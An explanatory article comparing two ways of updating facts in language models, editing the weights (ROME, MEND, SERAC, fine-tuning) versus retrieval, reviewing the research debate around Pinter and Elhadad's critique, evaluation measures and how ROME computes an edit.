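# Editing facts into a language model or looking them up: which is riskier for users

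## Two places a language model can take a fact from

People look up facts with large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A model can get a fact from two places. Training may have stored the fact in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Or the fact may be in the text the model is given when it answers, because a user pasted it there or the surrounding system found it in a search. Facts change after training ends, so whoever runs a model has to choose between altering the weights and supplying the text. Researchers have argued since 2023 about which choice exposes users to more risk.

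### Facts in the weights

BERT-large, a Google model from 2018 that many early studies used, has 340 million weights, and current models have far more. The network passes the words so far through many layers of multiplication and addition and ends with a score for every word in its vocabulary. A last step turns the scores into probabilities. With θ standing for all the weights together, the model computes

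$$p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1};\ \theta)$$

that is, the probability of the next word given the words before it. During training the program reads real text, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly so that the real word would have scored higher. (BERT learned by guessing blanked-out words instead, to much the same effect.)

The model picks up facts as a by-product of this process. Suppose Ruth Keller was chief executive of Norvale, an invented ferry company, when a model's training text was collected. If enough articles in that text mention her job, the model will give "Ruth Keller" a high probability after the words "The chief executive of Norvale is". If Daniel Osei replaces her after training ends, the model will still name Keller.

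Researchers write such facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Norvale, chief executive, Ruth Keller). *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) counts a model as knowing the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___". The facts a model can state this way, from its weights alone, are its parametric knowledge. An update replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation, as in (Norvale, chief executive, Ruth Keller → Daniel Osei).

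Updating a fact in a database means changing one cell. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) write in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* that updating a fact in a language model is difficult because the fact is spread over many weights, and changing any one of those weights may disturb many other facts.

### Facts in the context

The second source is the context, the words $w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}$ in the formula above. The context is all the text available to the model when it answers. Adding a press release about Osei's appointment to it can sharply raise the probability of "Daniel Osei" without changing θ.

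Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, automates this. A search component fetches passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before it writes an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They built a system on 21 million short Wikipedia passages and ran a test very close to the Norvale case. They listed 82 political offices whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", once with the 2016 Wikipedia and once with the 2018 one. With the matching edition, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong edition, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. Replacing the documents was therefore enough to change most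 of the answers, with no further training.

The two sources do mix, though. On a standard set of search questions, the same system still correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, so the weights must have supplied at least part of those answers. An answer from a RAG system therefore doesn't always come from a document.

### Ways to give the model the new name

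The most thorough remedy is to correct the training text and retrain the model from scratch, or nearly so. Zhu and colleagues considered this reliable but impractical for a small number of facts, since finding every sentence that names Keller is hard and the training run is expensive. They also pointed out that a retrained model would be only about as accurate about the new chief executive as it is about anything else.

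Continued fine-tuning takes less compute because training resumes from the existing weights, on a small set of texts that give the new fact. Zhu and colleagues tried this with deliberately false changes, such as moving an Antarctic glacier to Asia. When they didn't limit how far the weights could move, the model learned the new facts but lost nearly all the others. Capping the change to each weight preserved much more. In a later variant, synthetic document fine-tuning, another model generates many documents that treat the new claim as true (news items about Osei, interviews, company histories), and the original model trains on those.

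Locate-then-edit methods try to make a more targeted change. They first look for the layers that seem to hold the fact, then change only weights in those layers. The best-known method is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The paper points to the middle layers when the model is processing the last word of the subject, which is "Norvale" in the running example.

A learned editor is a second network that changes a language model's weights. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained one that takes a question, the model's current answer and the desired answer, and computes a shift to add to the weights. They trained it to produce the desired answer while keeping changes to the model's other predictions within a limit. In their example, the edit changed the model's answer for the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to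 "Windhoek".

Another method leaves the existing weights alone and adds new ones. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) adds a single artificial neuron to the last layer for each mistake. The neuron should fire on the Norvale question, pushing the output towards Osei, but not on unrelated ones, so its training includes a penalty for firing on those.

The remaining routes keep the new fact outside the network. The crudest is a lookup table that overrides the model when it receives a known question. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) rejected this approach in *Editable Neural Networks* because it fails when the question is slightly reworded. SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, is roughly a lookup table that can handle rewording. It adds three parts to the original model, which stays unchanged. An operator writes the edit ("Who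 is the chief executive of Norvale? Daniel Osei") into a plain-text cache. For each question, a small classifier estimates the probability that each cached edit is relevant. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a separate small model, which Mitchell and colleagues call the counterfactual model, reads that edit with the question and generates the answer. Otherwise the original model answers.

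A passage in the prompt doesn't need these extra parts. A user, or the company that runs the service, puts a sentence about Osei in the context, and the model reads it. Live search fetches the passage automatically when a user asks the question.

Two questions sort these routes: whether the weights change, and whether the person who gets the answer can see where it came from.

| Route | Do the weights change? | Can the user see the source? |
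|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes, throughout | No |
| Continued fine-tuning | Yes, throughout or in chosen layers | No |
| Locate-then-edit | Yes, in a few layers | No |
| Learned editor | Yes, by a computed shift | No |
| Added parameters | Old ones stay, new ones join them | No |
| External store of edits | No | Rarely; the operator can read the store |
| Passage in the prompt | No | Yes, if the user put it there or the interface shows it |
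| Live search | No | Yes, if the answer links to what the search found |

The two columns nearly match, but SERAC is an exception. It leaves the original weights unchanged, yet the user still gets only a name, with no link to a source. The operator can read the entry on Norvale in SERAC's store and correct or delete it. The same is true when a company adds a passage to the prompt where users cannot see it.

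Surveys classify editing methods differently. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) splits them into those that modify a model's parameters, or weights, and those that preserve them. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides them into locate-then-edit, learned editors, additional parameters and external memory. Both surveys count external stores as "knowledge editing", but the dispute over editing is mostly about the narrower sense of changing a model's weights to change chosen facts.

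Storing facts in parameters and looking them up both have practical drawbacks. *ManiEdit* (2026), which presents a weight-editing method and so is not a disinterested source, lists the drawbacks of external stores: they depend on finding the right entry, struggle when a question is reworded, and need more storage and more computation per question as edits accumulate. According to *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), retrieval keeps knowledge easy to update but adds delay and lengthens the context, whereas a module that has absorbed a body of text into its parameters answers quickly but needs rebuilding or further training when a fact changes.

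### Interactive retrieval

Retrieval is interactive when the lookup happens during the conversation and the user can act on it. A live search that fetches three passages and writes an answer without showing them is not interactive. Suppose a user asks who runs Norvale, and the answer names Osei and links to a press release. The user can open the release and check its date, object that it announces only an interim appointment, or ask for a second source from outside the company. In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) prefer retrieval partly because a model can cite its source and let the user judge whether it is credible. An edited model asked for its source can only generate more text, because the edit stores a name without its provenance, the record of where it came from.

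### Four measures of an edit

Suppose an engineer has now edited the model so that Norvale's chief executive is Osei. Researchers check the result with four kinds of question.

Reliability measures whether the model gives the edited fact when the question uses the words of the edit. For example, the model passes if it answers "Daniel Osei" to "Who is the chief executive of Norvale?" Generalization measures whether it gives the same answer when the question is reworded, for instance as "Who runs the ferry company Norvale these days?"

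Locality is whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged. "In which city does Norvale have its headquarters?" is a fairly demanding test of it, because the question shares a subject with the edit but should get the same answer as before. Mitchell and colleagues deliberately included such questions, because an editor that doesn't affect answers on unrelated topics, such as mountains, may still corrupt the answer to a question that resembles the edit.

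Portability measures whether the model can answer questions that depend on the edited fact, such as "Where did the chief executive of Norvale go to university?" To answer, the model has to combine the new fact with something it already held about Osei. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the British prime minister is edited from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. The model may then name Sunak as prime minister and Akshata Murty as Sunak's wife, but still name Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife. Yao and colleagues, who introduced the measure, also test whether the edit holds when the question uses another name for the subject, and whether it works in reverse ("Which company does Daniel Osei run?").

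Three of the four are the same calculation on different sets of questions. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, slightly simplified, the score is the share of questions $x$ for which the edited model's most probable answer is the correct new one, $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{a} f_{\text{edited}}(a \mid x) = y\}$$

Locality is different. It compares the edited model with its former self:

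$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{edited}}(x) = f_{\text{original}}(x)\}$$

That formula does not measure whether an answer is true. If the original model placed Norvale's headquarters in the wrong city, an edit still gets full marks for leaving that answer unchanged. High locality means only that the edit did no further damage on the questions tested, though a user might take it to mean more.

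### How the two lines of work began

In 2019 Petroni and colleagues treated language models as possible replacements for databases of facts. On one set of open questions, BERT-large had the right answer among its ten best guesses 57.1% of the time, against 63.5% for a knowledge base built with a purpose-trained extraction system. Two responses to the problem of stale or wrong facts appeared in spring 2020. In April Sinitsin and colleagues published the first editing method, which trains a network in advance so that a few small steps can correct it later. They tried it on image classification and translation, and asked that an edit be reliable, local and efficient. In May Lewis and colleagues published retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Zhu and colleagues applied editing to the facts in language models that December, and in 2021 De Cao and colleagues added the requirement that answers to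 paraphrases change along with the answer to the edited question. (Part of what they called "reliability" is now called locality, so older scores need to be read with care.) Later that year *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) introduced a second learned editor, MEND, and ROME and SERAC followed in 2022. By May 2023 Yao and colleagues could compare ten methods. That October Pinter and Elhadad asked whether anyone should edit models to correct facts at all.

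## The case against editing, and the replies to it

In December 2023, Pinter and Elhadad published an opinion paper objecting to model editing in the proceedings of EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. They deliberately ran no experiments, argued by example, and urged readers to look for evidence on either side.

### The argument in steps

1. Language models recall facts too unevenly to serve as stores of facts.
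2. Training rewards plausible text, and a model picks its words partly at random, so it can repeat popular errors and contradict itself.
3. Some questions rest on a false assumption, and no new answer would correct them.
4. The world holds over 100 million notable facts, and they change faster than anyone can edit them.
5. An operator who edits only some facts has to choose which, and the choice introduces bias.
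6. Tests for side effects cover only some of the other facts, and mostly miss the unpopular ones.
7. One changed fact requires changes to others, and working them all out is so hard that an edit can at best approximate the result.
8. Work on editing encourages people to rely on models for facts.
9. Retrieval and a few other methods have a more achievable goal.

The conclusion is that developers should not rely on editing to keep a model's facts correct, and should use it only for purposes such as research into how models work.

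The evidence for uneven recall has aged the most. Pinter and Elhadad start from the 2019 test by Petroni and colleagues, in which BERT's top answer was right for about 26.5% of 51,000 triples. Later researchers found that even this score depended on one-word answers, a closed vocabulary and the exact wording of the question. Models of 2026 recall far more than BERT did, so the figure doesn't apply to them. A related finding, that models are more likely to answer correctly when the training text mentioned a fact more often, has held up better. A model may therefore be right about who runs Apple but wrong about who runs Norvale. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, saw much the same pattern in five newer models.

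The objection about randomness is weaker than it looks. Suppose a model gives "Daniel Osei" a probability of 0.8 and "Ruth Keller" 0.2, and the chat system picks its answer at random using those probabilities. Two users who ask the same question have a 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% chance of getting different names. An edit that raises Osei to 0.99 cuts that to about 2%, and an operator can turn off the random choice altogether. Looking facts up involves the same randomness, because a model that has just read a press release picks its words in the same way. The objection about training is harder to answer. If enough people write that Los Angeles is the capital of California, training rewards a model for repeating the mistake.

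Pinter and Elhadad illustrate the problem of false assumptions with the question "which government agency faked the moon landing?" An edit in triple form needs an object, and any agency would be wrong. The model should challenge the question or decline to answer it. They don't want to remove all facts from models, though, and they admit that a model that could not tell whether trees have leaves would be useless for most conversation. This admission weakens their case for retrieval, which assumes that developers can separate factual memory from skill with language, because the leaves example suggests that there is no clear line between the two.

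The figure of 100 million comes from Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia, which held 107,323,022 items on 17 October 2023. An item is a thing such as a person or a town, and most items carry several statements, so the number of facts is higher. Pinter and Elhadad also ask whether an edit is warranted for a 0.3% change in a population statistic, an obscure sports record, or a president's current location. If operators edit only the facts that matter, somebody has to decide which ones do, and may leave out facts about ferry companies.

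Edits are also more likely to disturb obscure facts by accident. Pinter and Elhadad cite evidence that facts with many Wikipedia readers are harder to dislodge from a model, and testers are less likely to have written a question that would reveal damage to an obscure one. Pinter and Elhadad fear that after many edits a model would stay useful on popular subjects but get worse on all others. A document collection also reflects somebody's choices, but leaving one document out does not damage the others.

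### Three claims that need different evidence

Pinter and Elhadad conflate three claims: that editing cannot keep up with changes in the world, that it does not work reliably, and that it encourages people to trust models for facts. Any one of them could be true without the others.

Whether editing can keep up depends on how fast facts change and how many edits a model can absorb. Thede and colleagues measured the rate of change by comparing successive copies of Wikidata. After filtering, they counted more than 100,000 new or changed facts in each of April, May and June 2024. The count misses some real changes, because the filters removed every case where a subject and relation had several objects. It also includes many old facts that someone had only just added, such as the doctoral adviser of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century.

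In the same study, ROME and similar methods wrecked the model within a few hundred edits. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 2 million edits with accuracy still high, enough for about 20 months at 100,000 changes a month. The method computes each change to the weights in a single step and can edit a model with 7 billion weights on a consumer graphics card. As a claim about quantity, "editing cannot keep up" is therefore much less convincing than it was in 2023. However, the paper's three measures cover only the edited question, its rewordings and unrelated questions, so they don't test whether the model draws the consequences of the new facts.

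The evidence on reliability comes from tests of edited models. He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, cite Pinter and Elhadad and agree with them. They applied ten editing methods to three models, making between 10 and 100 edits, and no method did well on all four measures: reliability, generalization, locality and portability. Most got sharply worse as the edits accumulated. The three researchers had an interest in the outcome because they were proposing a rival method, which leaves the weights alone, looks up the new fact and asks the model whether it is relevant before using it. But people who build editing methods also start from the problem of instability. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, still describe methods that edit weights as struggling with stability over a sequence of edits.

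*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises the more basic concern that an edit might produce the right name through a shortcut that doesn't depend on what the sentence means, much as an adversarial attack forces a chosen output. Standard tests would miss this because they neglect cases where the new answer would be wrong.

Testing the claim about trust would require a study of users. A researcher could tell one group that engineers had corrected a model's facts, tell another group nothing, and count how often each group checks the model's answers. Pinter and Elhadad cite no such study, but they observe that the public treats chatbots as a replacement for search engines and that disclaimers have barely changed this.

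The survey *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023) presents editing as a way to keep models in sync with the real world in real time, and *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) gives the same goal. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), which also presents an editing method, warns readers not to consider language models reliable knowledge bases. Few users read these papers, so if editing raises their trust, it probably does so by improving the answers. Any other gain in accuracy, including one from retrieval, would have the same effect. But unlike retrieval, an edit gives the user no source to check.

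### Why consistent updating is hard

The argument about computation comes from research older than language models. Suppose a program stores the statements that Keller runs Norvale and that Keller lives in Bergen, and has inferred that Norvale's chief executive lives in Bergen. A truth maintenance system, a kind of program that AI researchers developed in the 1970s, records each conclusion with the reasons for it. When an operator withdraws the statement that Keller runs Norvale, the system finds and withdraws every conclusion that depended on it.

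Contradictions cause more trouble. Suppose the program also stores the rule that Norvale has only one chief executive, and someone then adds that Osei is chief executive. The program could remove Keller, or it could drop the rule and list two chiefs, and either choice would be consistent. When many statements constrain one another, the program may have to search through combinations of what to keep and what to drop, and 30 statements allow more than a billion combinations. Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard if, roughly, every known method becomes impractically slow on some cases as the problem grows. Pinter and Elhadad cite a 1991 paper by Vladislav Rutenburg as showing that truth maintenance is NP-hard. For machine learning, they cite a 2020 proof by Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe that optimal continual learning, which means learning new tasks without losing old ones, is also NP-hard.

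From this they conclude that an edit will update related facts only approximately, and will most likely fail on the rarely seen ones. The first claim is fair, but the second doesn't follow from the theorems, which concern the worst case, not how often a fact appears in text. The worst case also doesn't describe the Norvale example well. Markowitz and colleagues point out that when one link changes in a knowledge graph (a database of triples), every chain of links that passes through it gives the correct result with no further work. If the entry for Norvale points to Osei, a query for the chief executive's home town follows the new link. The practical worry is that an edit to a language model often fails to update even these chains, as experiments on ripple effects had shown before Pinter and Elhadad wrote.

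Philosophers have studied the same problem as belief revision, or how a rational person should change their beliefs on learning something new. The classical theory, published in 1985, is called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. In this theory, a person either holds a belief or does not, and their beliefs must stay consistent. When new information contradicts old beliefs, the person should give up those that explain and inform the least, but philosophers have never agreed on a rule for identifying them. Bayesian theories replace yes-or-no belief with degrees of belief and adjust each one by the strength of the evidence.

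### Twelve problems, from people who want editing to work

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues took up this philosophical work and answered Pinter and Elhadad by name. They share many of the doubts but regard editing as necessary, because models in long use must be able to learn new facts and people should be able to control individual beliefs in a model. Their paper lists twelve open problems.

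Several of the problems concern measurement. If a biologist finds a new species and an edit records that it is a vertebrate, experts may disagree about what probability the model should then give to its being venomous. Editing datasets also contain claims too vague to be true or false, such as that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. Nearly all tests change a true answer to a false one, whereas operators want to correct false answers, and the errors of good models are hard to find. Other problems concern whether a model is an agent with beliefs of its own, a simulator of the many people who wrote its training text, or a passive database. A model can also express doubt either through its probabilities or in words ("I am 80% sure"), and an edit may adjust the wrong one. Hase and colleagues add that the right conclusion depends on the model's existing beliefs, and that making beliefs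 coherent takes computation that might be better used elsewhere. The remaining four problems bear most directly on the choice between editing and retrieval.

One objection to editing is the problem of many possible worlds. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possibility most similar to the actual world, but often nobody can say which that is. Even a simple update, such as that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, leaves open where the prime minister lives now. Likewise, an edit recording that Keller has left Norvale does not settle who runs it now. A test-writer then has no correct answer to score against, and a low portability score could reflect a bad question. Documents can leave the matter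 just as open, but a reader can see that the press release names no successor.

The problem of missing context is that a typical edit consists only of a prompt ("The Space Needle is in") and a target ("London"), with no source, supporting evidence, or conversation that might explain what the speaker meant. People use all of these when they decide whether to believe something. A model needs them too, because its developers want it to accept their corrections but resist falsehoods from strangers. Editing tests do not distinguish the two situations. Retrieval has a clear advantage here in principle, because a retrieved document, such as a press release, can have an issuer and a date. But Hase and colleagues note that models often rely on poor signs of trustworthiness when they answer from such documents.

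A corrigible system accepts changes from humans even when it has an incentive not to. Under what Hase and colleagues call complete corrigibility, a model would accept any edit from a trusted operator, however much it conflicted with the model's other beliefs. But nobody knows what should follow from an extreme edit. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. Hase and colleagues borrow an image from the philosophers Quine and Ullian, who described beliefs as a web in which those at the centre are harder to overturn than those at the edge. Edits to central beliefs would test an editing method hardest, but nobody can say what the correct answers would be after such edits. This matters little for a change of chief executive, but it matters if editing is to become a way of controlling what models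 value and pursue, which Hase and colleagues see as its most ambitious use.

The last of the four is that a model may have no learned mechanism for revising beliefs. An edit usually takes a few steps of training that raise the probability of one output after one prompt, for example "Cowboy Carter" after "Beyoncé's latest album is". It is unclear why this would change the model's other beliefs about Beyoncé. The model was first trained on a fixed body of text and later on a fixed set of human ratings, and neither stage required it to update its beliefs when given new information. Hase and colleagues mention one hopeful sign, an experiment in which models under further training sometimes relied more on sources that had proved informative.

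This seems to be the best argument for retrieval in their list, although they don't present it as one. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to use the words that came before it, and training rewarded that skill billions of times. A model uses the same skill when it reads about Osei's appointment and then answers a question, but editing doesn't draw on any skill trained this way.

### A test against an ideal reasoner

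Since real facts make poor test questions, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and generated 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of artificial sentences from them. The facts covered ten relations in five pairs, and in each pair the first relation made some values of the second more likely. For example, where people studied affected their probable occupation. The sentences could contradict each other, so the text might place someone at one school in six sentences and at another in four. The researchers then trained a language model from scratch on this text. The model had 83 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, but it memorized over 90% of the facts.

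The ideal reasoner was a Bayesian model that read the same sentences and counted. It started with a count of one for every possible answer. If $c_o$ is the number of sentences that give answer $o$, its probability for that answer is

$$p(o) = \frac{1 + c_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + c_{o'})}$$

Suppose only three schools exist and the text places a person at them six, four and zero times. The probabilities are 7/13, 5/13 and 1/13. Hase and colleagues treated an edit as extra evidence, just strong enough to bring the new answer to at least 0.95. To move this person to the third school, the edit has to count as 227 sentences, because (1 + 227)/(13 + 227) = 0.95. The reasoner then updates the occupation by averaging over schools:

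$$p(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\ p(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

If 80% of that school's graduates and 10% of everyone else were politicians, the probability that the person is a politician would now be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.77.

Hase and colleagues generated 5,000 test cases and edited the language model with a light form of fine-tuning that works much like ROME. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's school to San Salvador University. With that change, the reasoner's best guess at her occupation switched from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new school but did not update her occupation to match. The overall scores are the share of answers that matched the reasoner's.

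| Question | All edits, before → after | Edits that should change the linked fact, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
| A linked fact about the same subject | 93% → 76% | 97% → 1% |
| The same relation, another subject | 92% → 91% | 91% → 90% |
| Another relation, another subject | 92% → 92% | 98% → 98% |

The edits worked on the edited question and had little effect on other subjects. Accuracy fell to 1% on linked questions whose answers should have changed, as one would expect if the model kept giving the old answers. The model also became less consistent about the edited fact. Hase and colleagues compared the probability it gave a statement with the probability it gave to calling that statement true, and the average gap grew from 0.40 to 0.52.

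The 1% needs careful reading because the reasoner works out a person's occupation from their school alone. In this artificial world, everyone from the same school has the same chances, so the reasoner gives no special weight to sentences that state that person's occupation. A human who had read several times that Coates was a producer would not conclude that she was a politician on learning that she went to a different university. The test therefore shows that the edit did not follow the artificial world's rules, but following them is a stranger requirement than naming the prime minister's wife after a change of prime minister. Hase and colleagues also used a single editing method and a model too small to learn what "and" and "not" mean, and they accept that a larger model might do better. They did not give the model the new fact as text to read, so the experiment cannot show that retrieval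 would have scored higher.

Results in an appendix are more favorable to editing. In a small test on facts the model had failed to learn in training, edits raised accuracy on those facts from 0% to 100%, while accuracy on the linked facts fell only from 100% to 97%. Operators want to use editing to correct real errors like these.

### What the critics concede

Pinter and Elhadad acknowledge that retrieval does not remove all their worries. When a system draws on both weights and documents, it is hard to tell which produced a given phrase, even when the two disagree. An obsolete fact that appeared often in training may override the document. They cite a test on current events in which GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, often used the retrieved information properly but still often gave outdated answers. They consider provenance in such systems an open research question. This is a serious concession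 for an argument that favours retrieval because the user can see the source, since a link beside an answer does not prove that the answer came from the linked page.

They also criticize continual training, which they think shares most of editing's problems. They are more positive about concept erasure, which removes a broad attribute such as gender from a model's internal representations, because its goal is narrow enough to check. They accept editing for interpretability, the study of how models work inside. A researcher who suspects that certain weights hold a fact can change them and see whether the model's answer changes. No user relies on the edited model, so side effects from the edit don't harm users.

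### The replies on behalf of editing

One reply is that editing can be useful without correcting every error. An operator may have one harmful error that can't wait for the next training run, and *Fast Model Editing at Scale* describes a method that needs only a single question and its desired answer to make an edit. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) applies editing to one kind of mistake, in which a model writing code recommends software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it, so these errors are worth fixing even if millions of harmless ones remain.

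The argument from 100 million facts doesn't apply to this use, but the argument about reliability does, since the operator still has to find out whether the edit holds when a question is reworded and what else it changed. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), which itself presents an editing method, warns of inconsistent answers when updates conflict and calls for verification and monitoring in real use. That is feasible for ten edits, because someone can write a hundred questions about each, but not for 100,000 edits a month. However, an operator with only ten facts to update could also put ten sentences into every prompt and leave the weights unchanged.

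Markowitz and colleagues defend editing on engineering grounds. Editing changes only the weights, so software built around the original model can run the edited one without other changes. Retrieval changes how the whole system works. Their example is MeLLo, which needs a database, breaks each question into smaller ones, and calls the model and the database several times before it answers. This takes longer, and they say it also alters how the model behaves on tasks other than answering questions. A company with a model inside a translation tool or an offline device may have good reason to care about these differences.

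MeLLo is an elaborate system, though. Thede and colleagues used a much simpler one, which fetched the two closest entries from a store of facts, and found that it at most doubled the time per answer after half a million updates. Gu and colleagues also object to retrieval because fetched text may conflict with what the model has already learned. They are right, and Pinter and Elhadad had already conceded the point. A drop-in replacement is convenient, but users can get a different answer from the model today than they got yesterday, with no explanation on the screen.

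Some researchers now use the word "editing" broadly enough to cover some methods that look facts up, which removes part of the dispute. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) defines editing without regard to method, so putting a new fact in the prompt counts. Jung and colleagues call their method knowledge editing, but it selects relevant facts from retrieved information, adds them to the question, and lowers the probability of the model's old answer as the model writes. Pinter and Elhadad's arguments about damage to the weights don't apply to such a system, though their arguments about provenance still do unless it shows the user what it retrieved.

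The most far-reaching reply is that consistent updating is hard wherever facts are stored, not just in a model's weights. A system that reads documents still has to work out what follows from them, and its stored documents can contradict each other. Adding a press release about Osei, for example, leaves every old article about Keller in place. To address this, Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, built a system that deletes or rewrites other entries each time a new document arrives, which amounts to truth maintenance. Thede and colleagues found that their retrieval system did well on single facts but barely improved answers to questions that combined two of them. It fetched both facts for only about 10% of those questions, and even when given both, the models, all fairly small, rarely combined them.

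Pinter and Elhadad therefore cannot use NP-hardness to argue for one method over the other. The remaining argument for documents is about timing. Editing has to prepare the model in advance for every question that might depend on the new fact, unless the model can later recall the fact and reason from it. A system that reads documents only has to handle the question it is asked, and if it answers wrongly, someone can still compare the old article with the new one.

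## How an edit writes a fact into the weights

To make a model name Daniel Osei as Norvale's chief executive, an engineer has to turn that fact into changes to particular weights. Locate-then-edit methods calculate these changes with a formula based on a simplified picture of how a model stores facts.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token it reads. This list is the token's hidden state, and every layer adds to it in two ways. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time, using two matrices, or grids of weights. The first matrix, together with a simple nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a longer list $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the list $v$ that the layer adds to the hidden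 state:

$$v = Wk$$

Editing methods treat $k$ as a key and $v$ as the value stored under it. When the model reaches the last token of "Norvale", $k$ is a pattern of numbers typical of that name, and $v$ contains some of what the model learned about the company in training, including that it runs ferries and that Ruth Keller heads it. Attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the question, where the model produces a name.

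In 1972, Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described matrices that work as memories. Suppose two keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ have length 1 and are at right angles. Multiplying the matrix $v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top$ by $k_1$ then returns exactly $v_1$, because $k_2^\top k_1$ is zero. If the keys are not at right angles, looking up one value also returns part of the other. A real layer has keys for many more subjects than it has dimensions, so its keys overlap, which is the main difficulty for editing.

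Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use the same picture in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, but warn that it describes what editing methods write and doesn't fully explain how a model recalls a fact. The picture does explain one limit of these edits. They work in only one direction because the key stands for the subject. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Likewise, an edit stored under "Norvale" would not teach the model to complete "Daniel Osei is the chief executive of".

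### Choosing the layer

ROME chooses a layer by causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researcher records every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle". In the second run the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls. The third run keeps the noise but puts back one hidden state from the first run, at a chosen token and layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state carried information the answer depends on.

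"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", the paper that introduced ROME, traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, brought back 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers at that token recovered 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. ROME therefore edits a feed-forward matrix in a middle layer and takes its key from the last token of the subject.

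In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing finds the best place to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, and used ROME to change each fact at nine layers. If tracing were a good guide, edits would work best where it finds the strongest effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

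Part of the reason is that ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But tracing hardly did better with other editing methods, or when the task was to erase or strengthen a fact. The choice of layer explained much less of the variation in those tests, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could hold a fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still credit tracing with pointing to the right token, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the engineer found where the model held Keller's name, and it doesn't show that the name is gone.

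### One fact: ROME

ROME needs a key $k_*$ for Norvale and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Daniel Osei". To get the key, the program places 50 short random texts before "Norvale", runs the model on each, and averages the keys at the last token of "Norvale". It finds the value by gradient descent, adjusting $v_*$ in many small steps to make "Daniel Osei" likely after "The chief executive of Norvale is". The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Norvale is a", so that the model still treats Norvale as a ferry company. ROME has not changed any weights yet.

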